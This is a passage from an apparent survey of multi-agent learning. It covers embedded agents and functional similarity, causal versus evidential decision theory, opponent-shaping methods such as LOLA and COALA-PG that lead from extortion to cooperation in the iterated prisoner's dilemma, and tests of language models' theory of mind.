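Suppose Ann is about to play the prisoner's dilemma with Ben and thinks two universes are equally likely. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in the first universe and 0.1 in the second, and they choose independently in both. Before she decides, Ann gives Ben a 0.5 chance of cooperating. If she cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, so the chance that Ben cooperates rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she defects, it falls to 0.18. Her choice gives her evidence about which universe she is in, but doesn't affect Ben's choice in either.

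Meulemans and colleagues call this kind of link *functional similarity* and measure it as shared information. If a universe combines a policy π with an environment ν, its degree of similarity is

S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν)) ].

In Ann's example, each policy and each environment has a prior probability of one half, and they always occur in the same pairs. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, so the similarity is one bit. If all four combinations of policy and environment were equally likely, the similarity would be zero. An agent whose prior contains no links between policies and environments behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

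Agents can be similar because they have a common origin, such as the same base model or shared genes, or because they independently found similar solutions to similar problems. Priors that favour simplicity also build in some similarity, because a universe with two copies of a program takes little more space to describe than a universe with one, while two unrelated programs need two descriptions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that AIXI's kind of prior, applied to universes, always contains such links between policy and environment, and that the links are arbitrarily strong for some pairs of the two.

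They also prove that an agent that keeps these links predicts at least as well, on average over its own prior, as one that drops them. The result doesn't show that any particular co-player is similar, or that similarity is as common as a simplicity prior implies.

The self-model can also make planning easier, because the agent can look one step ahead and use the self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. Once the self-model has learned to expect these one-step improvements, the next round of planning improves on them, so the agent in effect looks further ahead. Self-AIXI, an earlier design, works this way but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to give such an agent consistent beliefs about its own policy.

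Meulemans and colleagues prove that planning a fixed number of steps ahead approaches full planning under an extra condition. They also construct a case with a simplicity prior where it never does, unless the agent plans further ahead as time goes on. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead is still closer to what engineers can build, and it inspired a practical training method.

### When similarity favours cooperation

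With the payoffs above, let c be the probability that Ben makes the same choice as Ann, whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she expects 3c. If she defects, she expects 1 × c + 5 × (1 − c) = 5 − 4c. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when c is above 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance that Ben chooses the same as Ann | Ann expects from cooperating | Ann expects from defecting |
|---|---|---|
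| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 71.4% (5/7) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 82% | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. It is 75% in the version Meulemans and colleagues use, where a lone defector gets 3, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0.

They use this version to show how two identical agents might come to cooperate without being told that they are identical. The agents play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so neither has a reason to cooperate just to encourage cooperation later. Each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being drawn independently from a wide range of policies. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

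Suppose that α is 10%. Both agents defect at first, and since they are identical, their moves match every time. A copy would always match, so each match makes it more likely that the other agent is a copy. If one in eight unrelated policies would have defected in all of the first three rounds, the probability that the other agent is a copy after three rounds is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8), or 47%. If one in sixteen would have defected in all of the first four, the probability after four rounds is 64%. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards.

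So a run of mutual defection can lead to permanent cooperation. But if the agents' designer gave them a prior in which at least one in nine unrelated policies would defect forever against a defector, the evidence is never strong enough, and two identical agents defect forever.

### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, because a Nash equilibrium assumes that one player's policy stays fixed when the other changes policy. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including what it infers about the others from its own actions, and its observations do not contradict those beliefs.

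If Ann is certain to cooperate, we again divide zero by zero when we calculate what she expects Ben to do if she defects. To avoid this, Meulemans and colleagues start with beliefs that give every action at least some probability, which they call a "grain of uncertainty", and then let the uncertainty shrink. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, she thinks that if she defected, Ben would certainly defect too. In the limit, she is sure that both will cooperate, and cooperating is her best response.

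Ann could instead have given the ε to the outcome where only she defects. In the limit, she would be just as sure of mutual cooperation but would expect 5 from defecting. Both sets of beliefs fit a record of unbroken cooperation, so she can't tell from the record which is right.

An *embedded equilibrium* removes this freedom by requiring all the agents to judge departures using one shared distribution over the universes that could have arisen, given how the agents are related. For example, if everyone knows that a designer has put the same program in both players, the distribution might allow only universes where both have the same policy. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria don't correspond to any embedded one. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under a distribution in which the others' policies never change.

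The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see every move. Each agent's prior must have a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. A grain of truth means the agent's predictions give at least some fixed share of their weight to the true universe, including the agent's own policy. Then, for any ε > 0, there is a probability greater than 1 − ε that the agents eventually reach a subjective embedded equilibrium in which each agent's beliefs are within ε of the truth. If the agents also share the same beliefs, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If their priors contain no links between their own policies and others', Kalai and Lehrer's result about Nash equilibrium follows.

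The grain of truth condition is more circular when agents also predict their own actions. The true universe contains the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's prior, so changing the prior can change the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition with reflective oracles and with a related device of their own.

The result becomes much weaker when agents don't know how rewards work. Any combination of deterministic policies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable dogmatic priors. Embedded agents may be especially prone to this problem because they can treat departing from their policy as evidence that they live in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to such agents but leave this to later work.

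### Causal and evidential decision theory

The cooperative equilibria depend on agents treating their own choices as evidence. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome, given that it takes that action. Under *causal decision theory*, it considers only what the action would cause. If Ann followed causal decision theory, she would keep her estimate of the chance that Ben cooperates at 50% whichever action she was considering. She would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so she would defect.

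The best argument for the causal view is that Ann's choice doesn't change Ben's, so she does better by defecting whatever he does. Defecting gives her 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same argument applies to Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, where taking the second box adds 5 whatever policy the predictor has seen.

Philosophers often add a hypothetical example in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Quitting would be evidence that a smoker lacks the gene, but it would not change their genes, so the sacrifice would be pointless. An agent that cooperates only because its cooperation is evidence that others will cooperate seems to make the same mistake.

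The best argument for the evidential view is that two exact copies can never make different choices, so neither can get the extra payoff from defecting while the other cooperates. Two copies that reason causally get 1 each, while two that reason evidentially get 3 each, and both pairs can foresee this. Meulemans and colleagues add that causal decision theory treats a choice as an intervention from outside the world, which suits Alexei but not Emmy. Emmy's deliberation is part of the world she is predicting, so ignoring it as evidence makes her predictions less accurate.

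Evidential theorists also answer the medical example by arguing that people who already know how much they want to smoke learn nothing more about their genes from deciding to smoke. This reply doesn't undermine the case for cooperation between copies, because the copies share the process of deciding, which Ann hasn't finished.

Causal theorists can accept that cooperative copies do better and still deny that either copy should cooperate. A programmer who writes one program for both players causes both of their choices, so even on the causal view, the programmer should write one that cooperates. The dispute is about what the program should do once it is running. Bell and colleagues' results show a similar difference between choosing a policy and choosing an action, since the policy with the highest average reward may include actions that aren't the best ones given that policy. Average reward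 seems the better guide for a designer choosing a policy that others will respond to, but this doesn't settle how an agent should choose a single action.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed the *dependency equilibrium*, which allows for such links between players. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, this is a joint distribution over the players' actions in which every action a player might take has the highest expected payoff, given what the others will probably do if the player takes it. Mutual cooperation meets this condition if defecting would mean that the other player probably defects too.

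A distribution in which Ann and Ben each cooperate half the time and choose the same action 5/7 of the time is also a dependency equilibrium. Ann expects 15/7, or about 2.14, from either action. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, such as the one with the traffic light, a driver who ignores the signal assumes that the other driver will still obey theirs. Under that assumption, defecting is always better in the prisoner's dilemma. In a dependency equilibrium, if one player chooses differently, that is evidence that the other does too. Spohn argues that this can be rational because the players' decision processes may be causally linked. But the definition takes the dependence as given, so players still need some reason to believe in it.

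An observer may not be able to tell which kind of reasoning an agent uses. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that doesn't know how its environment works and considers the hypothesis that its own action makes the other player copy it. When the other player is an identical agent, this hypothesis fits every observation. If the agent gives the hypothesis enough weight at the start, it learns to cooperate because it wrongly thinks it causes the other player's cooperation.

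### Mistaken and faked similarity

If Ann cooperates because she overestimates how similar Ben is to her, she earns less than she would by defecting. Suppose Ben cooperates with probability q whatever she does. Cooperating earns her 3q on average and defecting earns her 1 + 4q, so she loses between 1 and 2 each time they play.

Repeated play can correct the mistake. In the example with the two identical agents, a co-player that always defects would look like a copy for four rounds. In the fifth, the agent would cooperate, get 0 instead of 1, and see that the moves differed. One mismatch rules out an exact copy, so the agent would defect from then on. In a game played only once, the agent cannot learn from the error.

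A record of matching moves can also mislead. Two unrelated agents that always defect match every time, but their record doesn't show what would happen if one of them cooperated. Ann needs to know the probability x that Ben cooperates if she does, and the probability y that he cooperates if she doesn't. Cooperating is better only when 3x is greater than 1 + 4y. She can't test whether their choices are linked by choosing at random, because even an exact copy of her would make its random choice independently.

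An agent that doesn't know its co-player's goal also can't infer that they will act alike just because they run the same program. Two negotiating agents might run on the same base model while one works for a buyer and the other for a seller, and the same method of deciding can then lead them to different actions.

A co-player that understands Ann's reasoning may also pretend to be similar to her. Suppose that a share s of Ann's apparent copies are real and always choose as she does, while the rest are impostors who always defect. She expects 3s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates if more than a third are real. When 40% are real, she averages 1.2 by cooperating, more than she would get by defecting, even though impostors exploit her in most of her games. But each impostor earns 5 when she cooperates, which encourages other players to become impostors. If the share of impostors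 rises above two thirds, she will stop cooperating, and the real copies will lose too. Ann's response to apparent similarity therefore partly determines how reliable it is as evidence.

Meulemans and colleagues' agents can in principle learn about impostors, because their hypotheses include universes containing computable impostors. But an impostor could match an agent's moves for a long time and defect only when the stakes were high. The convergence theorem guarantees good predictions eventually, but not necessarily before the high-stakes round. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations of their agents will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how accurate the agents' predictions would be without one.

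## Training agents against others that are also learning, 1998 to 2026

Nobody can build an agent that consults a reflective oracle or holds beliefs about every computable universe. Practical learning programs improve their policies by trial and error. The simplest way to train several together is to let each learn as if the others were a fixed part of its environment.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) is an early analysis of agents that learn alongside other learning agents. It compares learners that ignore the other agents with learners that observe them and estimate the value of each combination of actions. Even though all the agents in these games had the same goal, they could settle on an equilibrium that was not the best one.

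If a learner ignores co-players that are also learning, its estimates go out of date, partly because of its own actions, as happened to the matcher in matching pennies. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) call this problem *non-stationarity* in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*.

### How two independent learners come to defect

Most of this research uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1.

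Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, calculate how a selfish learner changes its policy when each player responds only to the other's last move. Such a policy consists of reciprocity, p, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and forgiveness, q, the probability of cooperating after the other player defects. If Ann cooperates slightly more often, Ben's rate of cooperation changes by r times as much, where r is Ben's p − q. Each extra act of cooperation lowers Ann's payoff by 1, and Ben's response adds 2r on average. She therefore gains by cooperating more if r is above one half and less if it is below.

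Suppose Ann and Ben both start with p and q at 0.5, so r is zero. If Ann cooperates one percentage point less often, she gains 0.01 per round and Ben loses 0.02. Ben makes the same change for the same reason, which leaves each 0.01 worse off. They then repeat the calculation and cooperate even less.

As defection becomes more common, a player's response to defection affects its payoff more often, so forgiveness falls faster than reciprocity. This makes r positive, but r never gets near one half. If both players take small steps, reciprocity has fallen to about 0.29 when forgiveness reaches zero. By then the players almost always defect, and their average payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.

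Each of Ann's steps improved her payoff against the policy Ben had at the time. But if she had raised her r above one half, Ben would have gained by cooperating more and would have learned to do so. A learner that treats Ben's policy as fixed has no reason to try this.

### Looking one step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, takes this influence into account. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, start from the ordinary "naive" learner. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected discounted payoffs. A naive agent 1 moves its policy in the direction that raises V¹ fastest, with step size δ:

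θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²).

A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its payoff after the co-player has taken one more learning step. It assumes that the co-player is naive and learns at rate η, so that

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²).

This step depends on θ¹, because what the co-player learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Differentiating through the step adds a term to the update:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

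In the new term, ∇₂V¹ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each change in the co-player's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how changes in agent 1's policy would change the co-player's next learning step. Their product favours policies that lead the co-player to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

At Ann and Ben's starting point, the naive update lowers Ann's reciprocity and her forgiveness, each at a rate of 0.5. The extra term raises her reciprocity at a rate of 2η and lowers her forgiveness at the same rate. If η is more than one quarter, her reciprocity rises overall, and she moves towards tit for tat.

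Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a version of this game in which every payoff is lower by 2. With the 2 added back, two naive learners averaged 0.01 per round and two LOLA learners averaged 0.96. When the two kinds played each other, the LOLA learner averaged 0.72 and the naive learner 0.46. An agent therefore earned more by using LOLA, whichever kind of co-player it had. In matching pennies, LOLA learners almost always settled on choosing heads and tails with equal probability, whereas naive learners kept adopting predictable policies that their opponents could exploit.

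To use LOLA, agent 1 has to know θ², the co-player's learning rule and rate, and V², which depends on the co-player's payoffs. Foerster and colleagues showed that an agent can estimate θ² by fitting a model to the co-player's past actions. They tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents that could see each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60% of the time.

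The estimate describes the co-player's current behavior. To predict how that behavior will change, agent 1 must also know the co-player's goals, so LOLA is not "uncoupled" in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense. If agent 1 is wrong about the co-player's payoffs, it can predict a learning step in the wrong direction, and its attempt to influence that step may backfire.

A later method, Advantage Alignment, avoids LOLA's second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which uses *advantages*, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's average in that situation. The agent adds a term to its own advantage:

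βγ · (its own past advantages, discounted and summed) · (the co-player's advantage now).

This term rewards actions that help the co-player if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the co-player if it has gone badly. The method handles more than two agents and environments much larger than the prisoner's dilemma, but it still needs an estimate of what each action is worth to the co-player.

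### When both learners expect a naive one

LOLA assumes a naive co-player, so two LOLA learners are both wrong about each other. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call such learners' behaviour "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other's learning without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to this expectation. When both agents act on it, they can move away from a point where naive learners would have converged.

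A learner could instead assume that its co-player uses LOLA, or that the co-player expects LOLA, and so on, as in a level-k model. Foerster and colleagues found no advantage in going one level above LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a LOLA learner, a second-order learner earned 0.83, while another LOLA learner earned 0.96. Willi and colleagues showed that the sequence may not converge, even in simple games. In one game, they measured how far two learners' assumptions about each other were from being true. When the learners assumed that the co-player would take large learning steps, this error grew from 128 for LOLA to 131,072 for the sixth-order version. When the assumed step was a tenth as large, the error shrank from 0.08 to 0.000002.

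Willi and colleagues' own method, COLA, trains two neural networks to produce a pair of learning rules that correctly anticipate each other, rather than working up through the higher orders. This removed the inconsistency even where the higher orders diverged. Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent rules can leave good resting points, although researchers had suspected that LOLA could do so because of its inconsistency. Their agents earned nearly the best possible total in the prisoner's dilemma, though without learning tit for tat. COLA requires access to the co-player's payoffs and parameters, so it doesn't help an agent that meets a stranger.

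### Extortion over many updates

LOLA accounts for only one of the co-player's learning steps, but a co-player may take thousands. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS, 2022) treats the co-player's entire course of learning as one long game. The agent plays many ordinary games in a row, the co-player updates its policy between them, and the agent learns to maximise its total reward over the series. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that this works without an explicit model of the co-player. If the co-player's learning rule stays the same, the long game is stationary, and standard reinforcement learning applies.

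Against a naive learner, the most profitable policy in the long game is usually extortion. Suppose Ben is the naive learner, and Ann cooperates 60% of the time after he cooperates and never after he defects. Her r of 0.6 is more than one half, so Ben gains by cooperating more and eventually cooperates every time. He then averages 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per round, while Ann averages 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The split is unfair, but Ben still does better than he would if both defected.

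Meulemans and colleagues used this to explain how selfish learners can come to cooperate:

1. An agent that takes account of its co-player's learning learns to extort naive learners. This happened even when the agent began by always defecting.
2. When two extorters meet, each has a policy that makes it worthwhile for the other to cooperate more. If Ben adopts Ann's 60% policy, both of them at first get nothing, but each can now gain by being more generous. Further training turned such pairs into cooperators.
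3. Both kinds of co-player are necessary. An agent that meets naive learners has a reason to give up pure defection, and an agent that meets other extorters has a reason to become fairer. Groups with both kinds of agent learned to cooperate, while groups of learning-aware agents alone stayed at mutual defection, because none of them could watch another one learn.

This account also explains some of LOLA's behaviour. A LOLA agent models its co-player as a naive learner that starts from the co-player's actual policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the co-player, so the agent is in effect dealing with a naive learner and a fellow shaper at once. If it looks many steps ahead, the simulated learner no longer resembles the co-player, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that two such agents earned little because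 each tried to extort the other. When a new naive learner trained against one of these policies, it learned to cooperate on unfair terms.

This is harder in practice because a naive learner usually averages over a batch of games before it updates, so a single action has only a small effect on what it learns. Meulemans and colleagues' training rule, COALA-PG, adds up these small effects across the batch. They found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game relative to these effects. In mixed groups, neural networks trained with M-FOS ended up defecting, while those trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners.

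Results were similar in a game about a shared orchard, where apples grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a nearby river. The COALA-PG agents got naive co-players to do more of the cleaning, but those co-players still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods.

### Cooperation among agents that don't know whom they face

In this account, one group of agents learns quickly and another slowly shapes the first, but Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that the same agents can do both. Their agents are neural networks that take in the whole history of the current game. They can recognise what kind of co-player they have and adjust their play within the game, although their weights change only between rounds of training. This is called *in-context learning*, and large language models also do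 it.

The agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies. Each fixed policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew each probability at random from between 0 and 1. They did not tell the agents which kind of co-player each one faced, so an agent could find out only from its co-player's moves.

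The experiments used two learning algorithms. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. It treats the co-player as part of the environment and does not model how the co-player learns. Predictive Policy Improvement is a practical algorithm related to the embedded agents that predict their own actions. It trains a network to predict the agent's future actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards actions with higher predicted rewards. The network then trains again on the resulting games.

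Across 10 runs with different random seeds, agents trained with either algorithm came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then tested two changes separately. In one version, they told each agent at the start of a game whether it faced a learner or a fixed policy and, if a fixed policy, its five probabilities. In the other, they removed the fixed policies, so agents trained only against another learner. Each change led to mutual defection with either algorithm.

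Agents did worse with more information because their cooperation depends on not knowing their co-player. An agent that doesn't know its co-player has to test it and respond to what it finds. This works well against the fixed policies, since some of them reward cooperation and others are safe to exploit. But responding also makes the agent easier to influence. A co-player that is slow to cooperate but rewards cooperation can lead it into cooperating on unfair terms. During training, each agent learns to do this to the other, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation as before.

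An agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate policy for that case. It doesn't have to work out what its co-player is like, so it has no reason to keep responding to what the co-player does, and the co-player gains nothing by trying to influence it. Both agents then do best by defecting. Removing the co-players with fixed policies has much the same effect, because the agents never need to tell different co-players apart.

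Weis and colleagues tested each step of this explanation separately. They first trained an agent only against fixed policies, and it learned to identify each one and find a good response within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second learned to extort the first, earning about 0.9 per round with the predictive algorithm and 1.25 with A2C. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. With the predictive algorithm, both became more cooperative within each game and over training. With A2C, they moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defecting. The last step is therefore less reliable than the main result suggests, at least in isolation.

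They also analysed the predictive algorithm's fixed points, where each agent's network is the best available predictor of the games that the networks themselves produce. Such a point is much like a stable forecast in performative prediction, and if the networks predict perfectly, it is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. The proof that fixed points exist does not show that they are cooperative, and the versions of the experiment that ended in defection suggest that many are not.

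### How far the result extends

The experiment covers one small game with a fixed length of 100 rounds. An agent that could count the rounds would gain by defecting in the last one, and a co-player that expected this would defect in the round before. Weis and colleagues argue that their networks are small enough for 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, but more capable agents might not treat the game as endless.

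Later in 2026, Lee, Wang and colleagues found the same combination of extortion and cooperation by a different method. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, they trained a network called DUOS to act as a learning rule. After each 20-round match of the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS uses the agent's own experience and payoffs to update the agent's policy. By the end of 50 matches, a naive co-player cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%. When the researchers froze the agent's policy after the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the continuing changes to the policy drew the co-player into cooperating. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

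The result of training DUOS against itself only partly supports the idea that selfish extorters become cooperators, because Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their two payoffs. This averaging already favours cooperation, since a copy gained from exploiting the other only if their total payoff rose.

Lee and colleagues report results for the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. Both get 3 if both swerve, and both get 0 if they crash. Agents trained with M-FOS and with a similar method, SHAPER, always went straight. DUOS agents did not yield to them, so the two sides mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the M-FOS and SHAPER agents had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners. Mutual extortion can therefore also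 end in conflict, and the co-players that agents met earlier may affect which outcome they reach.

Cooperation that depends on mutual extortion also does little to protect an agent that can adapt but cannot extort. Weis and colleagues' frozen agent was in this position, as were the naive learners in the other experiments. Such agents may do better than under mutual defection, but their opponents set the terms of cooperation.

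Wolfe and Plotkin found that learners can come to cooperate without extortion. They simulated populations of 2,500 naive learners, each improving its policy against everyone else's. When all of them learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When their speeds varied widely around the same average, they became generous, always returning cooperation and forgiving almost half of all defections. Forgiveness collapsed first in both cases, but in the varied populations, slow learners that had started with high reciprocity still had it at that point, which made cooperation worthwhile for the others. Cooperation required a varied population, as in Weis and colleagues' experiment, but here the agents varied in how fast they learned.

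In both experiments, the agents didn't know how the co-player would behave, but they didn't have to work out what it wanted. The learners in Weis and colleagues' pool all had the same payoffs, which never changed, and the fixed policies had no goals. DUOS comes closer to dealing with unknown goals, since it isn't given the co-player's payoffs after training. But Lee and colleagues trained a separate rule for most of the games, against co-players whose payoffs they had chosen, so each rule may already reflect what a typical co-player in that game wants. When they used the prisoner's dilemma rule in Chicken, it still came third in their tournament, but a rule trained on Chicken scored higher.

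In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) have an agent estimate its co-player's payoffs from its own. The agent predicts how the co-player will reply to each of its actions, then calculates what the result would be worth to it if the two traded places. It learns one policy that adds this value to its own and another that subtracts it, and switches between them depending on whether the co-player cooperates. A single such agent could get standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

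The method requires the game to have the same structure for both players, though their payoffs can differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both must rank the four outcomes in the same way. In matching pennies, a matcher that imagined trading places would wrongly conclude that its co-player also wanted the coins to match. So far the method works only with two players.

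## Tests of language models among other agents, 2023 to 2026

Like the networks that Weis and colleagues trained, large language models can adapt to a co-player within a single game, and they start with far more knowledge of how people behave. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well these models understand other agents and how well they act on that understanding.

### Answering questions and acting on the answers

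*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to respond rationally to them during an interaction. A model might correctly predict that its opponent in matching pennies will keep showing heads, and still fail to show the side that wins. Riemer and colleagues found that many open models predicted others well but struggled to adapt, even to partners with very simple policies. Later researchers also use "literal" for the ability to answer questions about what others believe.

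Early tests were mostly literal, and many copied the Sally-Anne task from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands false beliefs will say that Sally will look in the basket. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that newer language models solved many such tasks, which suggested that theory of mind had emerged without anyone training for it. Tomer Ullman and others then showed that small changes to the stories could make the models fail. Some critics suspected that the models, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, relied on accidental cues. *ToMBench* (2024) describes the results from this period as inconsistent and even contradictory. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), leading models usually passed the short tests by 2026, and researchers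 had moved on to longer stories.

Yi and colleagues asked what makes the longer stories hard. They had GPT-4o translate each story into a list of formal actions, and an ordinary program then tracked where everyone and everything was. When GPT-4o answered from the program's record, its accuracy rose from 61% to 88% on one benchmark and from 42% to 89% on another. People scored 83% and 94%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in keeping track of events, although 27 of the 40 remaining errors the researchers inspected were mistakes in reasoning from a correct record. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) got GPT-5.4 to 100% on a benchmark with up to four nested beliefs, using a procedure that rebuilds the story from each character's point of view in turn.

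With such help, models can now answer many direct questions about beliefs. It is less clear whether they act accordingly, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes a gap between "knowing" and "doing".

### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. The benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some rooms, can send only a few messages, and has some private information. In one task, an agent knew which cabinet an object belonged on but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. To check that the private information made the tasks difficult, the researchers first ran each task with all of it revealed and discarded the task if the agents still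 failed.

On the hard half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, but they correctly answered questions about what their partners knew 45.0% of the time. The 45.0% is an average over single attempts, which is a different standard from succeeding in all three. The table uses single attempts throughout.

| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: questions answered | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: questions answered |
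|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

The gap on the hard tasks is still large by this measure. Gemini Pro completed 20% of them once and none of them twice. On the standard tasks, there is no gap on average, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering questions. How the researchers made the tasks may explain part of the difference. A coding agent wrote new tasks from examples, and earlier models had failed to complete 90% of the examples used for the hard tasks, compared with 80% for the standard tasks. This selects for tasks that are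 hard to carry out, but not for hard questions. The researchers also counted some missing attempts by Kimi, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek as failures.

Juneja and colleagues reviewed 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In eight cases, for example, an agent did its own part but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it had been told. *ToMAS* (September 2026) still cites the 0% score, but companies have released several stronger models since the test, so the score doesn't show what the best current models can do.

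### Changing what someone believes

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (June 2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, found that the gap had almost closed for one model. In their test, a model has to give characters certain beliefs without talking to them, by moving objects and sending people from room to room. For example, to make a character named Olivia wrongly believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen, the model could let her see it there, send her out and then move it. Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

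Six models and 40 people attempted 600 tasks, with 120 goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the human group, although people's results varied less across settings. On tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well at acting as at answering questions about matching stories, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of completing such a task were about one eighth of its odds of answering the questions correctly.

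Every model created true beliefs more easily than false ones, and so did people. A false belief takes more work because the agent has to hide evidence from the character. Slater and colleagues nonetheless see the pattern as a good sign for alignment. The characters watch but have no goals, and they move only when the model moves them, so the model never has to consider what they expect of it.

### Choosing the same word

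*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) uses a game based on *Schelling points*, options that people pick because they stand out and others seem likely to pick them too. Each game pairs a model with a copy of itself. Each copy gets a profession, and both see the same four words and try to pick the same one without communicating.

Suppose that one player is a chef, the other is a gardener, and the words are "knife", "spade", "herb" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what:

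- If both know both professions, they should choose "herb", which is related to both.
- If only the chef knows the other's profession, the gardener has no reason to think of cooking and will probably choose "spade". The chef should therefore choose it too.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "house", because a word linked to one's own job won't stand out to the other player.

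In each case the prompt tells both players who knows what, and that the other player knows this as well.

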